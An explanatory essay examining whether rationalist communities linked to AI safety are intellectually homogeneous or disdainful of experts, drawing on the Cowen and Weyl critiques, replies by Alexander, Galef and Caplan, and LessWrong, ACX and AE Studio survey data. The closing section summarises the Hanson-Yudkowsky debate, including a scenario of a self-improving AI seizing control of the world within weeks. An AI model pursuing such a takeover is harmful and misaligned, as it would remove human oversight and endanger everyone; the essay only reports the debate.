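# Are rationalist communities close to AI safety intellectually uniform and dismissive of outside experts?

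## The rationalist community and the two accusations against it

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who try to hold more accurate beliefs and act on them more effectively. It grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s and is unrelated to the rationalism of Descartes. Its main meeting places today are LessWrong, an online forum, and Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the blog of a San Francisco Bay Area psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander. Many rationalists think that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity, and some helped found AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

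Critics accuse the rationalist community of intellectual homogeneity, meaning that its members share a narrow set of assumptions, methods and sources. They also accuse it of disdain for experts, meaning that its members discount specialists in other fields out of a low opinion of them, without first learning the specialists' reasons. These accusations matter outside the community because many prominent people in AI come from it or from neighbouring groups. In September 2026 the journalist Josh Marshall described a growing unease about this in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’*. He said he had no expertise on AI but called the popular versions of these groups' ideas absurd. He added that absurd ideas among people who worry about AI would not show that AI is safe.

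### From a group blog to a movement

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, became the main writers on a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. It was about how to form more accurate beliefs despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and other predictable errors. Yudkowsky posted almost daily, and readers came to call his essays there the Sequences. They cover psychology, physics and ethics, but a recurring idea is Bayesianism, the view that people should assign probabilities to their beliefs and adjust them as evidence comes in.

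Early in 2009 Yudkowsky used these posts to seed LessWrong, where anyone could write. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, some of the first users came from SL4, his mailing list for transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology). In the forum's 2013 survey, a quarter of users said they had found it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. So some of the likeness among early members came from who chose to join rather than from reading the forum.

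The community then became less centred on LessWrong. According to the EA Forum, around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to fiction and Alexander left to start his own blog, Slate Star Codex, which became Astral Codex Ten in 2021. LessWrong declined so much in 2015 and 2016 that some people declared it dead. *A Brief History of LessWrong* credits the recovery to a team under Oliver Habryka, which relaunched the site in 2017 with its first full-time developers. By then Alexander's blog had more readers than LessWrong, and many of the blog's readers had never used LessWrong.

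Two organisations in Berkeley, California, are part of this history. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called the Singularity Institute until 2013, is Yudkowsky's AI safety organisation. The Center for Applied Rationality, which began in 2012 as an offshoot of MIRI, runs workshops on reasoning techniques.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, overlaps heavily with the rationalists but also has other roots. Alexander describes it as a merger between people who wanted to save lives, for instance by curing malaria, and people who wanted to protect the long-term future. The rationalists also overlap visibly with AI companies. The writer Sheon Han, a long-time reader of the blogs, recalls in *Rat Traps* (2024) that an attentive reader could watch the group that became Anthropic, a leading AI developer, form there.

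### Who counts as a rationalist

The rationalist community has no formal membership, and people who half belong often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". In a 2016 passage that the LessWrong wiki quotes, Alexander looked for a belief that makes someone a rationalist and could not find one. He ruled out an interest in being rational, which plenty of outsiders share; transhumanism, since many transhumanists are not rationalists and vice versa; and Bayesian statistics, which almost everybody agrees is useful for some purposes. He joked that the defining belief must be that Yudkowsky is "the rightful caliph", then answered seriously that the rationalists are a tribe whose members met through LessWrong and befriend, date and work with each other. Like other tribes, he wrote, they "found a rallying flag, and then developed a culture".

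If that is right, critics can't show that the whole community is homogeneous by quoting one doctrine, because members don't have to accept any particular doctrine. Disagreements between members aren't enough to disprove the accusation either, since people can disagree about conclusions for years while sharing the habits of thought that determine which arguments they take seriously.

Outsiders have defined the community in very different ways. When the journalist Ezra Klein explained the term on his podcast in 2017, he named LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, Hanson, the podcaster Julia Galef and, with some hesitation, the economist Bryan Caplan. *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics*, an essay in the newsletter Slow Boring, goes wider and counts books by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and the psychologist Philip Tetlock as important parts of the rationalist world. Hanson,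 Caplan, Ord and Tetlock are all academics with specialist training, so the picture of rationalists as amateurs who ignore the universities looks much less plausible if the term includes them than if it covers only LessWrong regulars.

There is a similar gap between Yudkowsky, the founder, and his readers. Han complains that a recent essay by Yudkowsky on universal basic income barely engages with the research on that subject, and that his style has long had a streak of condescension and insularity. Even if this is entirely fair, it is a criticism only of Yudkowsky. Han had enjoyed reading the Sequences and followed several of the blogs, but never went to a meetup or took part in the forum. Under another of Yudkowsky's posts, of some 7,700 words, the top comment picked out the one paragraph that contained most of the argument and doubted that the rest justified its length. One comment proves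 little about thousands of readers, but it suggests that people can read Yudkowsky without adopting his manners. His habits matter where he has had real influence, as at MIRI and on the early agenda of AI safety, but they are poor evidence about a typical ACX subscriber.

### Cowen's complaint

Tyler Cowen, an economist and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, gave the most quoted version of the first accusation in reply to Klein's question. In *Excerpt from my chat with Ezra*, he said the rationalists should call themselves the irrationality community, "because it is just another kind of religion". He called their outlook "an extremely culturally specific way of viewing the world" and said travel would teach them this.

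People who repeat Cowen's line about religion usually leave out its context. He began by saying that he read and enjoyed all the writers Klein had listed, that this was obviously a kind of endorsement, and that there was nothing wrong with having a distinctive ethos. He objected to the notion that this particular ethos is the true, objective vantage point, which he called "highly objectionable", and he thought some of those writers were guiltier of this than others. His complaint was that rationalists mistake a local outlook for a neutral one, not that they resemble each other. He was speaking in a rapid-fire round and gave no examples, so the exchange is limited evidence.

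### Weyl's campaign and what he took back

Glen Weyl, a partial insider, made a longer case. He is an economist who designs auctions and voting systems, and he founded RadicalxChange, a movement for redesigning markets and democracy. Weyl (2019), in *Why I Am Not A Technocrat*, attacked the belief that experts trained in formal methods should settle most policy questions, with the public judging only the results. He argued that any formal model leaves things out and that a closed circle of modellers will tend to miss the omissions that do not hurt people like themselves. He said his own book, *Radical Markets*, had many of the same faults.

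Near the end, Weyl described the rationalists as a part of the technocratic elite that takes its outlook to an extreme, is "especially insular" and has made that outlook a philosophy of life. The passage closest to the second accusation is about effective altruists, whom he described as an outgrowth of the rationalists. He wrote that they rank their own methods above those of the humanities, continental philosophy and the more humanistic social sciences, and that the community "tends to dismiss input not formulated in rationalist terms". He had a similar complaint about work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He said its researchers paid little attention to whether ordinary users could understand and correct an AI system, although such questions were a major focus of human-computer interaction, another branch of computer science.

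Weyl accuses rationalists of trusting economists, statisticians, computer scientists and analytic philosophers while refusing to listen to anyone whose knowledge comes in another form, including historians and tenants in public housing. He is not accusing them of despising experts in general, since technocrats trust experts a great deal.

Scott Alexander (2021), in *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*, called the portrait of his community "completely fictional". He argued that Weyl had used the word "technocracy" for several separate questions, including whether experts or the public should decide, and whether to decide by fixed rules or human judgement. In his view, fixed rules often protect against the biases of the powerful because anyone can inspect them. Alexander was less careful with the disciplines that Weyl had accused the community of ignoring. He asked whether the list was not "usually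 code for stuff like queer theory, postcolonial theory, and postmodernism", and although he allowed that these fields might have valuable insights, he did not discuss any work from them. He also skipped Weyl's section on AI, which he thought was kinder than responding to it. These parts of his reply could be read as showing a trace of the attitude Weyl had described.

Yet Alexander also published Weyl's answer as a full post on his own blog, *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*, and made a standing offer to do the same for anyone else he might criticise. In it, Weyl conceded that he had done limited research on what rationalists believe, and hoped they were not as he had painted them. But he maintained that they would not justify themselves in terms that people who think differently could accept. He also cited Audrey Tang, the Taiwanese digital minister, as someone who had been immersed in the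 movement and recoiled from it. Alexander replied that he had never met Tang in his ten years in the movement, and suspected that Weyl was counting anyone in Silicon Valley who liked reason as a rationalist.

Weyl eventually agreed with something close to that diagnosis. On 5 October 2021 Weyl (2021), in *Why I was Wrong to Demonize Rationalism*, gave up the campaign. What he withdrew was this:

- He had singled the rationalists out. He disagreed at least as deeply with religious fundamentalists and ethno-nationalists and had never gone after them in the same way. He put the difference down to guilt and shame at having once thought like a rationalist himself.
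- He had treated the community as a stand-in for Silicon Valley and, to a lesser extent, had confused it with effective altruism. The technology industry runs on companies and venture capital, and most people in it are far less interested in ideas than rationalists are.
- He had exaggerated the group's power and hinted at conspiracy, which he now called "basically hateful".

Weyl mostly stood by his criticism of the community's thinking. He wrote that his distaste for the great majority of rationalist writing had only grown, and that many of the arguments in the critical pieces he had circulated were still reasonable. He thought rationalists drew on a narrower range of influences than the required curriculum at a university like Stanford, and that they were less diverse demographically than even the technology industry. He still saw a "lack of epistemological diversity", by which he meant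 that members accept only a few ways of establishing that something is true. But he now credited rationalists with being open to a wide range of ideas, provided that someone puts the ideas in their terms, and with worrying about dangerous technology more than the rest of Silicon Valley does. He described the essay as "more a confession and warning than an apology". When a reader summarized his position as thinking worse of rationalists than before but regretting being mean, Weyl answered that this was why he had not called the essay an apology.

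Defenders therefore cannot cite the retraction as withdrawing the accusation of homogeneity. But the accusation is only limited evidence of homogeneity, because Weyl said his impression came from "a few dozen of the most cited blog posts", and a community's most cited posts are the most likely to contain its shared ideas.

### What the accusations do not mean

Weyl complained that rationalists are too alike in both their backgrounds and their ideas. These claims need different evidence, because people with similar backgrounds can disagree about fundamental questions, and people from many countries can share a creed. Weyl's theory of blind spots implies that people with similar lives will overlook similar things. That may well be true, but data on age, sex and education can't establish it. Political labels can mislead in the same way. Han reports that in the 2024 ACX survey about 35% of respondents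 called themselves liberal, 30% social democratic and only 20% libertarian, but still complains of a "monoculture of intellectual sources", with a few favourite books and a group of blogs that cite each other. Both observations can be correct, since people with different politics can read the same things.

Disagreeing with experts is also different from disdaining them. Alexander, arguing against Weyl, cited research in which a simple statistical formula diagnosed psychosis better than doctors did. Doctors who were given the formula and could overrule it usually still did worse than the formula alone. Someone who prefers the formula for that reason is rejecting expert judgement, but on evidence about the experts' performance that they could examine and dispute. The same preference would be disdain if it rested on a feeling that psychiatrists are not very bright. A researcher who has never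 heard of human-computer interaction is not disdaining that field either, though neglecting it may do just as much harm.

### Three tests of fairness

An accusation against a community can be true and still be unfair. Each of these two accusations must pass three tests to count as fair.

An accusation has to be accurate about the people it names. The rationalist community has published publicly online since 2006, so critics can find an arrogant quotation from it on almost any subject, and quotations alone cannot show what is typical of the community.

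It also has to distinguish rationalists from comparable groups. Cowen's phrase "culturally specific" is surely true of rationalists, but it is also true of economists and Jesuits. Weyl at least named his comparison groups, though the university is a strange choice, because it requires a broad curriculum precisely because students would read more narrowly on their own. It would be fairer to compare the posts rationalists cite most with the papers an economics department's members cite most.

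Finally, the thing described has to be a fault, and the two sides may disagree about that even when they agree on the facts. When Weyl said that effective altruists privilege rationalist methods over all other kinds of knowledge, Alexander embraced the description. He replied that those methods were the reason people like Ord had tried to estimate the danger of pandemics, and the reason Open Philanthropy, a leading EA funder, had spent almost $50 million on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness between 2014 and 2019. Weyl, writing a few months before COVID-19, had listed biological catastrophes next to alien ones as extremely unlikely. Alexander's point is sound but limited, because epidemiologists had been warning of pandemics for decades, so the rationalists' methods led them to the same conclusion as the specialists. The third test is harder to apply when rationalists using these methods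 reach different conclusions from specialists.

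## What surveys show about how alike rationalists are

Rationalists survey themselves often. Members ran eleven surveys of LessWrong users between 2009 and 2024, and Alexander surveys ACX readers in most years. Both sets of surveys cover people's backgrounds, such as sex and education, and their beliefs about politics, religion and AI. Only the answers about beliefs are direct evidence of how alike rationalists are intellectually.

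The latest published results from LessWrong come from the 2024 survey, which 279 people answered. Another survey opened in December 2025, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's index of survey posts, lists only the questionnaire. Astral Codex Ten's survey is much larger, with 5,975 respondents in 2025, according to its *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025).

Both surveys relied on volunteers. In *Take the 2025 ACX Survey*, Alexander asked Astral Codex Ten readers for 20 to 30 minutes and offered free subscriptions to five randomly chosen respondents. Those who agreed are probably keener on the blog than the average reader. The effect is clear in the LessWrong survey, where 27% of respondents had written a post that reached the front page. The survey's organiser did not believe this could be true of users in general.

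### Backgrounds

Respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey had similar backgrounds. Of those who answered each question, 91.6% were male at birth, 77.9% were non-Hispanic white, and 57.7% worked in or studied computing, including 15.4% in AI. Their median age was 31, and about half lived in the United States. The survey's organiser thought the forum looked roughly like a computer science PhD programme.

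The 2024 results are probably not a fluke of low turnout, although only 279 people responded, down from a peak of 3,083 in 2016. The 2023 survey had twice as many respondents and nearly the same results: 89.3% were male at birth, 78.9% were non-Hispanic white and 56.5% were in computing. The 2024 results may still not represent LessWrong as a whole if the same sort of person answers every year, and about half of that year's respondents had taken an earlier survey.

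In November 2025 the same organiser compared the ACX survey with the General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of American adults.

| | ACX readers, 2025 | US public, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male | 87.8% | 44.6% |
| White | 86.8% | 70.3% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 50.6% | 14.3% |
| Married | 44% | 41% |
| No religion | 77% | 27% |
| Democrat | 65% | 28% |
| Republican | 10% | 26% |
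| Independent | 3% | 44% |
| Other political affiliation | 22% | 3% |

The organiser warned readers to be suspicious of this comparison because an AI system wrote most of the code and he was new to working that way. To match the two surveys' left-right scales, the code for one chart ranked ACX readers against each other and spread them evenly across the American scale. This would make any group look moderate on average, even a group of communists, so the chart can't show where ACX readers stand politically.

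The percentages in the table are simple counts, which are harder to get wrong, but they have problems too. Women are about 51% of American adults but 55% of the General Social Survey column, so the organiser probably used the raw answers without the weights that correct for who responds. ACX readers are not all American either. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten worked out that almost 75% of the 2025 respondents lived in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland, so at least a quarter lived elsewhere. Foreign readers may explain part of the difference in party affiliation, since many have no American party to name, but they are too few to explain a 50-point gap on religion.

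Still, software engineers would also be more male, educated and secular than Americans overall, so the table provides little evidence about whether rationalists are unusual among people with similar backgrounds.

### Religion, ethics and politics

Rationalists agree most about religion. 64.4% of LessWrong respondents called themselves atheist and not spiritual, 13.5% atheist but spiritual, and 10.9% agnostic. About one in nine believed in a god of any kind.

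The respondents mostly did not get their atheism from their parents. About 63% of the LessWrong respondents described their childhood family as theist, whether committed or lukewarm, and only 18% as atheist and not spiritual. ACX readers come from somewhat more varied religious backgrounds than the American public. Among ACX readers, 39% have a Protestant background, 27% Catholic and 11% Jewish, compared with 48%, 31% and 1% of the public. The surveys don't show whether people became atheists after joining the community or were already atheists when they joined. Only the first would suggest that the community changes its members' minds in one direction.

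Most LessWrong respondents (61.8%) also accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, the ethical view that the rightness of an action depends on its results. Another 14.6% chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, and 7.9% chose deontology, which starts from duties and rules. The remaining 15.7% picked "other" or "no answer".

Respondents' politics are more mixed. Liberals made up 36.4% of LessWrong respondents, libertarians 27.5% and social democrats 17.8%. This is a real division, since libertarians and social democrats disagree about most of what governments do. Few respondents were on the political right, with conservatives at 5% and reactionaries at about 1%. ACX readers also lean away from the right. Only 7.4% had a favourable view of Donald Trump in a survey run weeks after he won a presidential election, up from 4.3% the year before.

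The comments on Astral Codex Ten are a poor guide to what its readers think. Alexander reports that whenever he writes about crime, the comment section seems full of people demanding harsher punishment. Yet 86% of survey respondents wanted no jail time for a first-time shoplifter, and 66% wanted a month or less for someone caught for the tenth time.

### Putting a number on it

It would help to have one figure for how varied a group is. Political scientists use one, the effective number of groups, to compare party systems. To calculate it, take each group's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result:

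effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

Four groups with 25% each give 1 / (4 × 0.25²), which is 4. If one group had 97% and the other three had 1% each, the result would be about 1.06, which fits the intuition that there is effectively only one group. Squaring the shares makes large groups count for much more than small ones.

ACX readers are less varied in party affiliation than Americans in general, as measured by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. The shares among ACX readers are 0.65, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.22, which give about 2.1, compared with 2.9 for the US public. On LessWrong, the same calculation gives about 4.1 for the eleven political labels and about 2.3 for the four answers on moral theory.

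These results depend heavily on how the survey's designer drew the categories. Counting LessWrong's liberals and social democrats as one group, which many Americans would think reasonable, would lower the political figure from 4.1 to 2.7. Excluding "other" and "no answer" responses lowers the ethics figure from 2.3 to 1.7. LessWrong users also had eleven political labels to choose from, while the comparison sorted ACX readers into only four groups, so the figures of 4.1 for LessWrong and 2.1 for ACX don't show that LessWrong is twice as politically varied.

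The gap between ACX and the public is fragile for the same reason. Much of the American figure comes from the 44% who call themselves independents. If they all had to name the party they prefer and split evenly, the public would be about 50% Democrat and 48% Republican, and its effective number would drop to 2.1, the same as for ACX. Americans would then be split almost evenly between the main parties, while ACX readers favour the Democrats by more than six to one. The effective number wouldn't show this difference, because it measures how evenly people are spread across categories and ignores which categories they are in.

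The result for religion is even odder, because ACX readers and the American public appear almost equally uniform. With the coarse categories in the comparison, ACX readers score about 1.6 and the public about 1.7, since 77% of ACX readers are non-religious and 73% of Americans are theists. Putting Baptists, Catholics and Muslims in one category ignores important differences between them, but an atheist could say the same about the different kinds of non-believer.

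So the effective number is useful only for comparing groups that answered the same question with the same options, and even then it needs checking against the actual shares. It modestly supports the claim that ACX readers are politically less varied than Americans, but it can't show how varied rationalists are in general.

### Disagreement about AI

ACX readers are divided over whether to fear AI, although outsiders associate rationalists with that fear more than with any other belief. In the 2025 survey, 43% were worried about existential risk from AI, meaning the danger that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future (17% extremely and 26% somewhat). Another 22% were neutral, and 35% were either not very worried (22%) or not worried at all (13%). The effective number is about 4.8 out of a possible 5, which means the answers were spread almost evenly.

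In the General Social Survey, 68% of Americans said they were somewhat or extremely worried about AI taking over people's jobs. Because that question was about jobs, the result isn't comparable with the lower figure for rationalists and doesn't show that they are calmer about AI than the public.

A bigger problem with using the ACX split to defend the rationalist community is that only 12.7% of respondents to the same survey said they identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist. Another 43.6% said "sorta" and 43.6% said no. The blog's most committed readers could agree with each other even though its readership as a whole is divided. The split does show that people can read Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years, without being worried about it.

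LessWrong respondents are closer to the core, since 45.5% considered themselves members of the LessWrong community and another 42.4% said "sorta". They gave probabilities, in percent, for a list of claims. The quartiles of their answers are more informative than the averages. For example, the average probability that a god exists was 14%, but half of the respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 20% or more. In each row below, a quarter of respondents answered at or below the first figure, and a quarter at or above the third.

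| Claim | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans are causing significant global warming | 90 | 95 | 99 | 88.5 |
| There is a god | 0 | 1 | 20 | 14.2 |
| A person frozen today will one day be revived | 3 | 10 | 30 | 21.7 |
| We live in a computer simulation | 2 | 15 | 40 | 25.8 |
| The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct | 20 | 50 | 75 | 48.5 |
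| A catastrophe will kill at least 90% of humanity before 2100 | 10 | 30 | 65 | 38.7 |

Respondents mostly agree about climate change and religion, and disagree about much of the rest. The median probability they gave the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality, was exactly 50%. Yudkowsky argued at length in the Sequences that this interpretation is clearly the best one, so the answers would cluster near 100% if LessWrong users simply took his word for it. However, the median may be 50% because many people had no idea, rather than because they had thought about it and disagreed.

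Yudkowsky has also promoted cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival. Half of the respondents gave it a 10% chance or less of working, and only 5% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork.

The catastrophe question asked for the chance that nearly everyone dies this century from any cause, including pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. The disagreement is substantial, since someone who thinks the risk is 10% should probably live quite differently from someone who thinks it is 65%. However, three quarters of the respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. A critic could fairly say that most respondents are alarmed and are disagreeing about how alarmed to be. Answers varied similarly on when the singularity would occur, the point at which technological change driven by AI becomes too fast for people to follow. The middle half of the answers ranged from 2032 to 2060.

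The format of these questions also limits what they can show. Weyl's complaint was about which ways of knowing rationalists accept, and the survey required everyone to express their belief about God as a number between 0 and 100. A historian or a theologian might object to putting such a belief into a number at all, and people who do probably skipped the question or never opened the survey. The answers could therefore vary widely even if everyone who gave one agreed that a number was the right way to answer.

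### AI safety researchers and effective altruists in 2024

Surveys of rationalists may miss the people whose opinions affect AI most. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. They included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that men outnumbered women about nine to one. Around 55% of respondents identified as progressive to some extent, and only four people identified as conservative. These figures closely resemble LessWrong's, which is unsurprising because AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting there, so researchers who never visit the forum had little chance of being counted.

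The more useful part of the survey asked people for their own opinion on various statements and then for their guess about what the community thought. Respondents were good at guessing which research directions their colleagues found promising. They were much worse on some other questions:

- Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do about everything a person can) within five years, but they thought that most of their colleagues did.
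- They expected the community to see alignment research and making AI more capable as incompatible goals, and most of the community disagreed with that.
- They overestimated how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, by a factor of about 2.5, and underestimated how much they valued hard work and getting on with people.

In these cases, alignment researchers thought their field was more uniform, or more extreme, than it was. Outsiders who know the field from its loudest members will probably make the same mistake, since even insiders make it about people they work with. Berg and colleagues also found that more than 55% of respondents wanted alignment to become more multidisciplinary, again more than respondents had guessed. This is some evidence against the idea that the field is content to be narrow, though researchers may want other disciplines involved without listening to them.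 These answers are from 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI, so the one about timelines in particular is out of date.

AE Studio surveyed about 250 active effective altruists at the same time. About 30% thought the movement's shift towards longtermist causes had been good, and about 35% thought it had not, which surprised AE Studio's own staff. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future should be a top moral priority, and many critics see it as dominating effective altruism. As with the alignment researchers, respondents had expected the others to be more enthusiastic about the shift.

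The people who run the larger EA Survey disputed AE Studio's reading of this. In their data, the most involved effective altruists ranked AI risk and pandemic prevention above global poverty and animal welfare, while less involved members gave poverty more priority. They thought the movement was better described as two camps than as one lukewarm group. The wording may explain part of the conflict, since AE Studio asked how promising each cause was and the EA Survey asked how to divide resources, and a person who finds every cause promising still has to choose which ones get the most. Both sides agreed that a large minority thought the movement had shifted too far towards AI and the long term, which is evidence against the movement being intellectually uniform.

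### What LessWrong users have read

The critics' best evidence from the surveys supports Han's complaint that rationalists draw on the same few books and blogs. In 2024, 41.1% of LessWrong respondents said they had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, which run to several thousand pages, and another 14.1% had read about three quarters. Fewer than one in ten had never looked at them. It is unusual for more than half of any group to have read that much by one living author, unless it was assigned.

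The figure is probably too high for LessWrong users as a whole, because the people most likely to finish the Sequences are also the most likely to complete a hundred-question survey. In the larger 2023 sample, 49% had read at least three quarters of the Sequences. The figure is certainly too high for ACX readers, most of whom identify as rationalists only partly or not at all. The two groups overlap. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, 47.8% of respondents had also taken that year's ACX survey, so when the LessWrong and ACX surveys agree, they are partly counting the same people twice.

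The answers on many-worlds and cryonics suggest that people can read an author without agreeing with him. But shared reading affects which examples people use and which objections they have already heard answered, and none of the surveys measured those effects. When asked in the 2023 survey for the worst thing about LessWrong, some members gave answers that the organiser found memorable, including arrogant people and the feeling of being in an echo chamber.

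## Shared assumptions, and disagreements within the community

Critics say rationalists share at least six assumptions: that beliefs are probabilities, that estimates should come as numbers, that consequences decide what is right, that complex things reduce to simpler parts, that economic ideas explain how people behave, and that general intelligence is the trait that matters most. A community can stay open to argument about a conclusion most of its members hold, but its members will find it much harder to discover a mistake in something people must accept before anyone will listen to them. So it matters whether rationalists argue for each assumption or make it a condition of being heard.

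### Conclusions and conditions of entry

The Bayesian assumption about probability comes closest to being a condition of membership. Under it, a person starts with a probability for a claim, called a prior, and adjusts it according to how much better the evidence fits if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Bayesian reasoning*, applies this to everyday life as well as to science. If the prior odds are 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and the evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%.

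LessWrong's guide for new users says "We are very Bayesian" and explains that members would rather give something a 1% chance than call it extremely unlikely. Moderators read every newcomer's first post or comment before it appears. They are more likely to approve it if it shows an understanding of the site's fundamentals, including probabilistic reasoning, or at least doesn't go against them. Newcomers may question popular positions, but moderators want them to address the arguments members have already made on whatever topic they write about. The standard is particularly high for posts about AI.

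LessWrong's moderators can reject a submission for ignoring the literature, as an academic journal would. But much of that literature is LessWrong's own, so they could turn away a specialist who knew a field thoroughly but had never read the forum. They publish rejected submissions, without usernames, so that other people can check their decisions.

The preference for numbers is less strict. In *The Bayesian Mindset*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives the example of paying $10 for a 1% chance of a $500 benefit, which is a bad deal because the chance is worth only $5. If you extend this reasoning to everything you care about, you get expected utility maximisation, which means choosing the action with the best average result, weighting each outcome by its probability. Karnofsky calls this an ideal that people can rarely follow literally, and he acknowledges that others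 find it much less promising. Some effective altruists avoid such calculations when the numbers are too uncertain. Ozy Brennan points out in *My Disagreements With "Doing EA Better"* that Animal Charity Evaluators gives no numerical estimate of its charities' cost-effectiveness, because it thinks the figures would mislead people.

Most LessWrong survey respondents lean towards consequentialism, but this is a conclusion they have reached rather than an assumption the community requires. The guide for new users doesn't mention any ethical theory, and a minority of members reject consequentialism without having to leave.

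Reductionism is also a conclusion, and Yudkowsky argues for it at length in the Sequences. In one of his examples, a hand is nothing more than its fingers, palm and thumb, and the separate levels exist only in our descriptions. Many scientists would agree, so this view barely sets rationalists apart. A newcomer who explained behaviour by an immaterial soul would probably be poorly received on a forum with so few believers, but no rule forbids making the argument.

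Klein described the community to Cowen as people who put ideas like signalling and cognitive biases first. Signalling is the idea from economics that people do many things partly to show others what they are like, for instance taking a degree to prove that they are diligent. Nobody has to adopt this habit of explanation, but it can make people worse at listening, since anyone who interprets an objection as signalling has an excuse not to answer it. Research on cognitive biases, by contrast, undermines the textbook economic model of people who choose rationally, so rationalists who use both ideas are not applying a single model of behaviour.

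In arguments about AI, Yudkowsky holds that a machine could have far more general intelligence than people do, and that this would give it enormous power. Other rationalists dispute how much power it would give. Among rationalists, intelligence is also a source of status. *Doing EA Better* is a critique that about ten effective altruists wrote after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. Its section *We are incredibly homogenous* describes an average effective altruist called Sam, who values intelligence highly and believes he has more than most. The description is a caricature, and AE Studio found that alignment researchers overestimated how much their colleagues cared about intelligence. But if people listen most to those who seem cleverest, that affects who gets heard just as a written rule would.

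### Galef's and Caplan's replies to Cowen

Cowen had complained that rationalists mistake their own outlook for a neutral one. Julia Galef, the podcaster whom Klein had listed as a rationalist, replied within days in *Contra Tyler, on “Is rationality a religion?”*. She agreed that rationalists are overconfident and have blind spots, but said the same of almost everyone else. She had seen rationalists at least sometimes try to correct for this, by asking for criticism or admitting uncertainty, but had almost never seen people in general do so. In her view, everyone assumes that their own ethos is correct, but rationalists are unusual in stating their premises and accepting that someone with other premises could reasonably disagree. She gave the example of utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total wellbeing, and said rationalists often wrestle with its flaws.

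If Galef is right, Cowen's accusation applies to people in general, and perhaps less to rationalists than to others. But she offered only her impressions, and a group that reads about bias for pleasure should easily compare well with people in general. Philosophers also state their premises, and being open about a premise doesn't make it less widely shared.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib, defended the community's method but attacked two of its conclusions. He said that Bayesianism and a constant awareness of psychological bias "provide the one true, objective vantage point". A commenter, Ilya Novak, pointed out that this is almost exactly the claim Cowen had objected to. Novak argued that Caplan could justify his method only by using it, and so was in no better position than a Catholic who trusts the Bible.

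Caplan first objected to consequentialist ethics. He said it faces devastating counter-examples, which most rationalists dismiss hastily because a theory that fits into one sentence appeals to logical minds. Alexander answered in the comments that about as many academic philosophers accept consequentialism as any other ethical view, so the specialists could hardly think the counter-examples devastating. Another commenter replied that philosophers know the counter-examples well, but every worked-out alternative faces some too. These replies show that consequentialism is a respectable position, but not why rationalists favour it so much more than philosophers do.

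Caplan also thought rationalists were too credulous about what he called sci-fi scenarios, including hostile AI and the idea that we live in a simulation. He wanted people to give any particular scenario of this kind a microscopic prior. Suppose two people agree that some evidence is 1,000 times as likely if a scenario is true as if it is false. If they both follow Bayes's rule, the one who started at 10% should now be above 99%, and the one who started at one in a million should be at about 0.1%. So someone can accept the community's method, as Caplan did, without accepting its views on AI.

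Alexander replied to Cowen and other critics in *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* (2017), writing that outsiders keep pointing out faults the community had already found in itself. He agreed that some of these criticisms had been fair in the early days of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. He expected that rationalists were still making terrible mistakes, but new ones.

Ashley Yakeley, a commenter, objected that Alexander had made up a weak critic and ignored better ones such as the writer Will Wilkinson. As Yakeley understood him, Wilkinson thought that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson on Twitter and that the weak criticisms were real and common. He may well be right about the weak criticisms, but the objection Yakeley attributed to Wilkinson is to the aim of the whole project. People can be very good at noticing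 their own biases without ever considering that objection.

### How deep the disagreements go

Prominent rationalists have disagreed in public for years about questions they consider vital. According to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 about how suddenly AI would transform the world. They debated it again in person in June 2011, and MIRI later published the whole exchange as a 730-page book.

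Yudkowsky thought it fairly likely that an AI good enough to improve AI would improve itself faster and faster, and might be able to take over the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson considered this quite unlikely and expected people to learn to copy human brains into software, which would quickly transform the economy. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate*, the statistician Haggstrom (2013) found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing but thought one of Hanson's objections might still be unanswered.

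That objection concerned Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would make people better at thinking, and so at building tools. Word processors help researchers write, including those who design word processors, but they haven't caused an intelligence explosion. Haggstrom's suggested answer was that writing might be only 2% of research, so even an infinitely fast word processor would speed research up by only about 2%. If 90% of research happened inside an AI's mind, infinitely fast thinking would speed it up tenfold, but no further, because the other 10% would take as long as before. Yudkowsky's scenario seems to need the AI to speed up that 10% as well, and Haggstrom wasn't sure why an AI could do this when a word processor couldn't.

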